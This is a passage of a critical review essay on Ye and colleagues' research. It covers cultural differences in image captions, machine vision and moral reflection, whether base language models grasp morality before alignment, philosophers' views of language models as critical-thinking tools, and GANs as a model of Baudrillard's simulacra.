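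Berger and Ponti's larger comparison suggests the same. In Crossmodal-3600, Japanese captions mentioned clothing 3.78 times as often as English ones. In two much larger collections of captions for the same 120,000 or so images, with about 2,100 annotators on the Japanese side alone, the ratio fell to 2.09. So a real difference remained when individual annotators had less influence. However, the instructions for the large English collection required annotators to describe all the important parts of the scene and leave out unimportant details, and the Japanese instructions did not.

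These differences are harder to attribute to culture. Ye and colleagues use language as a stand-in for culture because image datasets almost never record where annotators come from, but a French caption could come from Paris or Dakar. Across 31 languages, Berger and Ponti found that speakers of neighbouring languages tended to mention similar things, but the correlation with geographic distance was weak (0.34). Ye and colleagues noticed that Japanese captions tended to mention the background more, as psychologists had predicted. Berger and Ponti's English–Japanese comparison gives this mixed support. Japanese captions mentioned mountains more often, but English ones mentioned buildings, furniture and bodies of water more often.

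Ye and colleagues also tested whether a model learns these differences. They fine-tuned GIT, a captioning model, on 1,800 images with captions from one language at a time, and trained an eighth version on an equal mix of the languages. They then measured how much the content of each model's captions for new images overlapped with that of the captions from each language. Every caption was in English translation, so a model could not score higher just by using the right language.

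Models usually did best on the language they had learned from. With human captions, the Japanese-trained model scored 0.154 on Japanese captions, while the English-trained model scored 0.129. Chinese was an exception, as the Chinese-trained model scored 0.124 on Chinese captions, slightly behind the French-trained model at 0.130 and the mixed one at 0.131. The mixed model placed between first and third on every language, so variety in training did make it dependable. But a model can score higher by copying the habits of two annotators, and none of these tests measured whether it had become better at recognising what was in a picture. The study's first title claimed improved visual representations, which is more than these tests showed.

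The practical advice is more convincing. Translating English captions into Japanese produces Japanese sentences about what English speakers chose to mention. Ye and colleagues recommend collecting captions from native speakers and recording at least an identifier for each annotator, which would also let researchers separate the effect of a language from the effect of the two people who wrote in it.

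### *And Then the Hammer Broke*

Ye cites the caption study as an example in *And Then the Hammer Broke* (Ye, 2024), an essay he presented at a philosophy conference at Pacific University in Oregon. In the essay, he argues that machine vision, despite its harms, can push the people who build it towards moral reflection.

He begins with the feminist philosopher of science Donna Haraway, whose 1988 essay "Situated Knowledges" attacks what she calls the god trick, the illusion of "seeing everything from nowhere". She argues that all vision comes from a particular body in a particular place, and that people reach objectivity by combining partial perspectives and acknowledging that they are partial. A photograph of a distant planet depends on the position and limits of the instrument that collected the data, and on someone's choice of colours, even though it seems to show the planet as it is.

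Ye thinks that newer machines have changed the illusion, and that people now mistakenly attribute a god's view to the model instead of to themselves. He divides vision into perception, which picks out features, and cognition, which turns them into knowledge of an object. Haraway's telescopes only perceived, and people did the cognition. A modern vision model does both, and labels the object as a face, a tumour or an enemy soldier.

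The title comes from Martin Heidegger's example of a carpenter. She hardly notices her hammer until it breaks, and then she sees it as a particular object and herself as a particular person using it for a particular purpose. Real machine vision models also fail, but Ye argues that critics have treated machine vision as if it were Thor's hammer, which never does. Early programs relied on hand-written rules and could not cope with the variety of real objects, so researchers turned to large, diverse and carefully labelled datasets. In Ye's view, the engineers had reached Haraway's conclusion that reliable knowledge needs many partial perspectives.

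The moral step draws on the philosopher Iris Murdoch, who thought that much of morality lies in seeing a situation properly before any choice arises, and that fantasy gets in the way. Ye's example is a father so set on his son becoming a businessman that he can't see that the boy could live well as a philosopher. Ye applies this to war, where ideology can lead a soldier to kill without noticing what he is doing. But someone who builds a machine to do the killing has to collect pictures of "enemies", label their heads and program the shooting. Ye thinks that this work, and the failures along the way, can break the fantasy and make the builder see what the machine is for.

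In the essay, Ye describes harms in New York prisons, where facial recognition wrongly identified inmates' relatives as barred visitors, with Black and brown people especially affected. He also discusses camera networks in China that track individuals, and a drone that may have attacked retreating soldiers in Libya in 2020 without human direction. He says he does not want to redeem the technology.

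His argument depends on people noticing when the machine fails, but often they don't. Someone holding a broken hammer can see that it is broken, but a prison guard can't tell a false match from a correct one. The relative at the gate knows the match is wrong but has no control over the system. Confidence contours do more to address this problem than the essay does, because they show uncertainty to the person relying on the model before anything has gone wrong.

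Many of the worst uses of surveillance also occur when a system works as intended, such as when it correctly follows a dissident through a city. More diverse faces in its data would help it follow more people. This weakens the link with Haraway, who wanted observers to be accountable for the position they observe from. Pooling millions of views for one police force lets it see more without making it more accountable to the people it watches.

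Ye's claim that machine vision "remains transparent" is too strong as well. Builders must specify the task and the labels, but the model learns its own way of telling faces apart, which nobody writes down. Companies can also divide up the work that is supposed to prompt reflection. An annotator who spends the day drawing boxes around heads may never learn that the boxes will guide a weapon. Ye cites Hannah Arendt's account of how bureaucracy made extermination seem like routine administration, and companies can organise data labelling in much the same way.

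The argument holds in a narrower form: some builders will notice a failure, ask whose faces are missing from the data and then ask what the system is for. Ye's only evidence that engineers do this often enough to matter is the growing research on racial and gender bias in models. He accepts that people may simply fix the system and keep using it, as they would a broken hammer.

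## Language models, moral meaning and philosophical thinking

Developers train a base large language model (LLM) on text that includes a huge amount of moral argument, from novels and court reports to online quarrels. Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, argue that such a model grasps morality before anyone aligns it, and that aligning it may do harm. They wrote the paper for a workshop on moral psychology and philosophy at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

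### The argument that models already grasp morality

The argument starts from a theory of meaning meant to cover people, animals and machines. Meaning arises when one experience, the sign, picks out another, the object. A loud noise picks out a threat for an animal through the animal's biology, while a name picks out a person for someone who knows the language through a community's conventions. Pock and colleagues call an outside arrangement of this kind a context, and an agent's internal version of it a concept.

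A child forms a concept of fairness from many things, including rules about sharing and ideas about who deserves a reward. The child also very slightly affects what fairness means to everyone else by complaining "That's unfair!" Pock and colleagues treat society as if it were an agent with its own concepts, though they don't insist that such an agent exists.

1. Meaning consists of relations in which a sign picks out an object by way of a concept. It requires neither consciousness nor intention.
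2. A language model has such relations. The text it receives picks out the next word or piece of a word, by way of patterns that it acquired in training.
3. A language model can therefore mean things.
4. Morality, gender and race are social objects. Each consists of the many, often contradictory, meanings that people in a society have given it over its history.
5. Text contains most of what matters about morality in this sense, and a large base model approximates the whole body of text.
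6. A base model trained on representative text therefore already has the concept of morality, contradictions included.
7. Popular alignment methods such as RLHF push a model towards particular values and so remove part of that concept.
8. Anyone who wants AI to represent the diversity of human moral thought should therefore see these methods as limited, and perhaps as counterproductive.

The theory defines meaning as a relation between experiences, but nobody knows whether a language model has experiences. Pock and colleagues avoid the problem by asking only whether the model has relations between signs and objects. This makes their conclusion rather easy to reach, since a pocket calculator's input also reliably determines its output. They could reply that a calculator has not internalised any social practice. They answer the objection that people merely read meaning into a model's words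 by saying that people do the same with each other's words. This answer is incomplete, because people have other evidence about one another, such as similar bodies and upbringings.

Some philosophers defend the stronger view that AI systems have cognition. Cappelen, in *Philosophy of AI*, lists a book written with Josh Dever and subtitled *A Philosophical Defense of AI Cognition*. But the conclusion about alignment depends only on whether base models represent moral concepts in some detail, which researchers can test, and not on whether models have minds.

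### Moral concepts inside the models

In psychology, moral foundations theory sorts moral concerns into kinds such as care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. According to *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), models learn during pretraining to separate these concerns much as people do when they label text. This supports Pock and colleagues, because pretraining comes before alignment.

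For *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), researchers trained six linear probes, one for each foundation. A linear probe looks for a direction in the model's internal numbers that distinguishes one kind of text, such as text about loyalty, from other text. The cosine between two of these directions averaged 0.26, on a scale where 1 means the same and 0 means unrelated, so the models represented the six foundations in related but distinct ways.

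The same researchers also studied dilemmas, in which two values conflict. The direction for a dilemma partly combined the directions for its two values, but most of it was specific to the conflict. They conclude that the models represent the tension between the values rather than a judgement already made. Pock and colleagues would expect this of a concept that keeps its contradictions.

The arrangement of the six directions reflected the statistics of the training text. It showed no sign of the theory's division between values that protect individuals and values that bind groups together. This is weak evidence against the theory, because there are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in ten.

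A probe may also respond to something other than morality. "Stealing is wrong" contains a moral judgement, but it also contains the word "wrong" and states a rule. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) therefore adds sentences about norms that are not moral. A component that reacts equally to both kinds of sentence is responding to norms in general. Five annotators gave the moral sentences an average moral rating of 2.8 out of 3, compared with 0.2 for the non-moral sentences that the researchers kept.

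The same difficulty affects an example that Pock and colleagues use. They imagine a model that judges "helping a friend spread fake news" to be morally unproblematic. They suggest that developers might take this answer as evidence of a moral outlook that exists in society, instead of correcting it at once. But the model might have reacted only to the words "helping a friend". Without an independent check on what people think, nobody can tell whether the answer reflects a real outlook or is a mistake.

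A 2025 review, *Large Language Model Psychometrics*, is more sceptical, concluding that models mostly show sophisticated pattern matching rather than genuine conceptual understanding. One study it covers found "moral mimicry": when the prompt gave a model a liberal or conservative identity, the model produced moral reasons to match. Pock and colleagues have a good answer to this finding. Their theory is that a model holds many conflicting outlooks at once and has no steady view of its own, so it should be able to reason like either side. But if consistency would show understanding and inconsistency shows a grasp of society's contradictions, almost any behaviour would confirm the theory.

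### From grasping to acting

Fully understanding morality would not make a model behave well. A con artist has to understand trust to abuse it, and a base model that has learned how honest people and liars write can continue either kind of text. Alignment is mostly meant to make a model honest, rather than to teach it what honesty is.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks a model three questions about the same situation: whether it is right to report someone, whether people do report, and whether the model itself would. A model could answer that reporting is right but that it would not report. Neither answer would show what the model actually does. To find that out, researchers would have to give it something to report and the means to report it.

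Pock and colleagues accept part of this. They write that many practical uses require some alignment, and that a model which mirrors an unjust society will reproduce its injustice. They also acknowledge that the training text leaves out much of what communities with strong oral traditions think. They criticize developers for believing that they are giving values to a model that had none. In their view, developers are choosing some values over others and owe people an argument for the choice.

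Pock and colleagues prefer Constitutional AI, in which developers write down principles and the model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers. A model can do this only if it already understands the principles, so grasping morality in concept has a practical use. They think this method comes closer to what they call pluralism in concept, which treats each value as contested and shaped by its history. They contrast this with pluralism in content, which gives a model several values but a fixed version of each. But they concede that Constitutional AI also narrows a model's values, and they say the constitution could take any form. A model could therefore follow a cruel constitution just as well, and its grasp of morality gives the developers no reason to prefer a decent one.

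The claim that alignment is counterproductive needs evidence that training erases moral knowledge rather than only changing which answers a model gives. Pock and colleagues suggest that RLHF may make a model "forget" the history of a value, but in the same appendix they quote ChatGPT, an aligned model, competently summarizing Nietzsche's account of where fairness came from. They reply that a correct answer is not the same as an intact concept, but they propose no way to measure the difference. The roadmap's finding that aligned models give a narrower range of answers doesn't show that knowledge was erased either, because a model can stop expressing a view that it still represents.

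Testing the claim requires comparing the same model's internal representations before and after alignment. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* makes this kind of comparison, covering seven models in both base and instruction-tuned form. Pock and colleagues did not, so their case for "limited" is much stronger than their case for "counterproductive".

### Interviews with philosophers

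According to the Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships, Ye wants to develop AI for fields that work mainly with texts, including philosophy, history and literature. In *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024) asked philosophers what a language model would have to do to support critical thinking. They use the term to mean questioning assumptions, clarifying ideas and building new concepts, as opposed to getting work done faster.

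Ye interviewed 21 professional philosophers from 14 departments at doctoral universities in the United States. The team chose them from a wide range of fields, including ethics, aesthetics and the philosophy of physics. The interviews took place online, lasted 30 to 60 minutes and followed a loose script. Ye asked how the philosophers first arrive at an idea, what makes someone good to talk to, and whether a language model can do philosophy. He also asked whether they would use one for serious intellectual work, now or after plausible improvements.

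Five of the 21 interviewees had extensive experience with language models, 12 had limited experience and four had little or none. Those who had hardly used them tried GPT-4 during the interview, on a topic of their choice. Only one interviewee was using language models for research. The team labelled ideas in the recordings and transcripts as they came up, without a fixed list of categories, and grouped them into themes.

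The philosophers said their ideas usually begin with a puzzle they encounter while reading or talking to someone. They valued colleagues who listen charitably but also push an idea further and take intellectual risks. Such conversations often have no agenda. A few interviewees found language models useful for undergraduate teaching or for learning about an unfamiliar topic, but none thought the models could reliably help with the difficult part of the work.

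Many philosophers complained that the models had no point of view. They said the models presented every side blandly, avoided controversial questions and, when challenged, apologised effusively without addressing the objection. Some philosophers could talk a model into contradicting itself within a single session. One called the models "cowardly". Another said the models forgot earlier conversations, so their answers were general and lacked context.

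The other main complaint was that the models were passive. They only answered questions, which doesn't help someone who has not yet worked out what to ask. One philosopher compared talking to a model to conducting an interview, because it never said it was puzzled or asked what the other person thought.

These interviews are good evidence of how philosophers like to work, but weaker evidence of what would help them. The team did not compare work done with and without a model, and people can be wrong about what improves their thinking. Some of the complaints may be about GPT-4's default behaviour, since a user could have told it to take a side and defend it. Other objections would apply however much the models improved, because several interviewees valued thinking a problem through for its own sake, felt that their ideas had to be their own, or enjoyed talking to another person.

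### Selfhood and initiative

Ye and colleagues turned the two main complaints into a model that compares thinking tools by their selfhood and initiative. A tool has selfhood if it has fairly stable beliefs, opinions and memories, judges by them consistently, and changes its mind only for a reason. It has initiative if it sets goals that may differ from the user's and acts on them.

| | High initiative | Low initiative |
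|---|---|---|
| High selfhood | Interlocutor (like a colleague in open conversation) | Respondent (like a colleague asked for feedback) |
| Low selfhood | Monitor (like a survey article) | Language models of early 2024 |

Ye and colleagues propose three roles for future language models: interlocutor, monitor and respondent. A philosopher might write that a promise to someone who has since died is still binding, because breaking it would wrong the dead person.

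The interlocutor disagrees: "I don't think anyone can wrong the dead, and I said so when you were defending inheritance last week. But I'm curious about something else. Would you feel as bound if you had made the promise to a stranger?" It remembers its own position and takes the conversation in a direction the philosopher had not planned.

The monitor gives neutral feedback. Without being prompted, it flags the philosopher's assumption that every broken promise must have a victim. It also presents the view that breaking a promise damages a practice everyone relies on, and generates a question about why the draft discusses promises to the dead but not insults to them.

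The respondent sticks to the claim and answers from one settled outlook. Here it answers as a follower of Epicurus, who thought that death is nothing to us. "There is nobody left to wrong," it says, "though you may be wronging the family." The philosopher objects that slander can wrong someone who never hears of it. The respondent agrees, but replies that the victim of the slander still exists. The philosopher now knows that the draft needs an argument about existence as well as awareness.

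The roles are a useful guide for designers, but the model explains less than Ye and colleagues suggest. They derived its two dimensions from the philosophers' complaints about language models, so language models unsurprisingly score low on both. Books fit the model awkwardly. Ye and colleagues say that texts have high initiative because they carry out the author's intentions and not the reader's, but a book can't set itself a goal or react to anything. Books may help mainly because someone else wrote them, which is more a matter of independence than initiative.

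Selfhood also creates a problem when many philosophers use the same model. Colleagues are useful partly because they disagree with one another, but a popular interlocutor with one set of beliefs would bring the same views to every department. Steerable pluralism would help, since different philosophers could choose different outlooks. Overton pluralism suits the monitor better, provided the model states each view with some force, because the philosophers had already found models that tried to "see all sides" dull.

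### Which complaints still stand

The interviews concern the models of early 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated them with current ones. The simplest form of the complaint about memory is out of date, since OpenAI began giving ChatGPT memory across conversations that same year. To have a self, a model would also have to remember what it had argued and have a reason for changing its mind. AI agents can now carry out long tasks with little supervision, so "passive" no longer describes them well. But they mostly work towards goals that a user has set, and the philosophers wanted a partner who would find its own questions.

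The complaint that models echo the user has held up better. Mundada and colleagues found in 2026 that models cover fewer views once a user has revealed a belief, which is a version of the same problem. A respondent would also have to argue for unpopular positions, but most of the models tested for *POW* in 2025 would not or could not argue for authoritarian ones.

Philosophers' habits have changed as well. In Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026), the philosopher Dan Kaufman writes of academics "actively embracing AI in their research", though a blog post can't establish how many there are. *Using Large Language Models to Study Mathematical Practice* (2025) describes one such use, analyzing a large collection of texts for the philosophy of mathematics. It concludes that philosophers can now expect "sophisticated feedback" from leading models on whether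 a complex dataset supports or undermines a theory. Such feedback goes beyond anything Ye's interviewees thought reliable, but the philosopher still has to supply the data and the theory.

Such feedback also needs checking. *Large Language Models for History, Philosophy, and Sociology of Science* (2025) advises scholars to examine a model's output as carefully as they would examine the framing of a historical source, because models shape questions as well as answers.

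Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) raises a more basic objection. Readers have little time and can't check everything, so they need some sign that a text deserves their attention and trust. Human authorship is such a sign, on this view, because human experts think differently from language models, and better. The claim that human experts think better could become false as models improve. The objection is also stronger against papers written by a model than against the tools Ye and colleagues have in mind, because a reader has to take much of a paper on trust, while a philosopher can judge a monitor's question on the spot and ignore a bad one.

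### *Computational Production of Simulacra*

In an earlier essay, "Computational Production of Simulacra," Ye used an algorithm as a model of the French philosopher Jean Baudrillard's idea of the simulacrum, a copy without an original. The algorithm is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which produces pictures of people and things that never existed. The essay appeared in 2023 in The Garden of Ideas, the University of Washington's undergraduate philosophy journal.

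A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator G turns random numbers z into an image, and the discriminator D estimates the probability that an image x is real. They compete over a single quantity, which D tries to raise and G tries to lower:

E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over real images and the second over generated ones. If D receives equal numbers of both, its best estimate for any image is p/(p + g), where p is how common such an image is among the real ones and g how common it is among the generated ones. An image three times as common among the real ones as among the generated ones gets 0.75. If the generator matches the real images perfectly, every image gets 0.5 and D does no better than chance.

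Ye proposes looking for the same contest in society. The analyst identifies what produces the imitations, who defends the line between real and fake, and what drives the production, then asks whether the imitation wins, fails or remains in a stalemate. Ye notes that GANs in practice often never settle, and he uses this to argue against Baudrillard, who thought that images of nuclear war had displaced the real thing. In a cold war, each state bluffs and tries to see through the other's bluffs, so Ye expects the distinction between threat and reality to keep shifting without disappearing.

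He also applies the method to AI. Each time a machine matched some human ability, such as playing chess or Go, people narrowed their idea of real intelligence to exclude that ability. Ye thinks language models are making it harder to keep doing this.

His treatment of gender shows how loose the method can be. He casts capital as both the generator and the discriminator, but says another choice of discriminator would probably work too. If nearly any choice fits, the method can't show which one is right. Ye also says that a generator must not be "uncreative", because the discriminator would soon learn to recognise a single repeated image. But in practice, GANs often produce only a narrow range of images, a failure that engineers call mode collapse.

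The comparison fails most seriously on how the discriminator learns. During training, the discriminator receives labels showing which images were real, and it improves by correcting its mistakes. A state that suspects a bluff may never find out whether it was right, and nobody has a set of correct answers for real intelligence.
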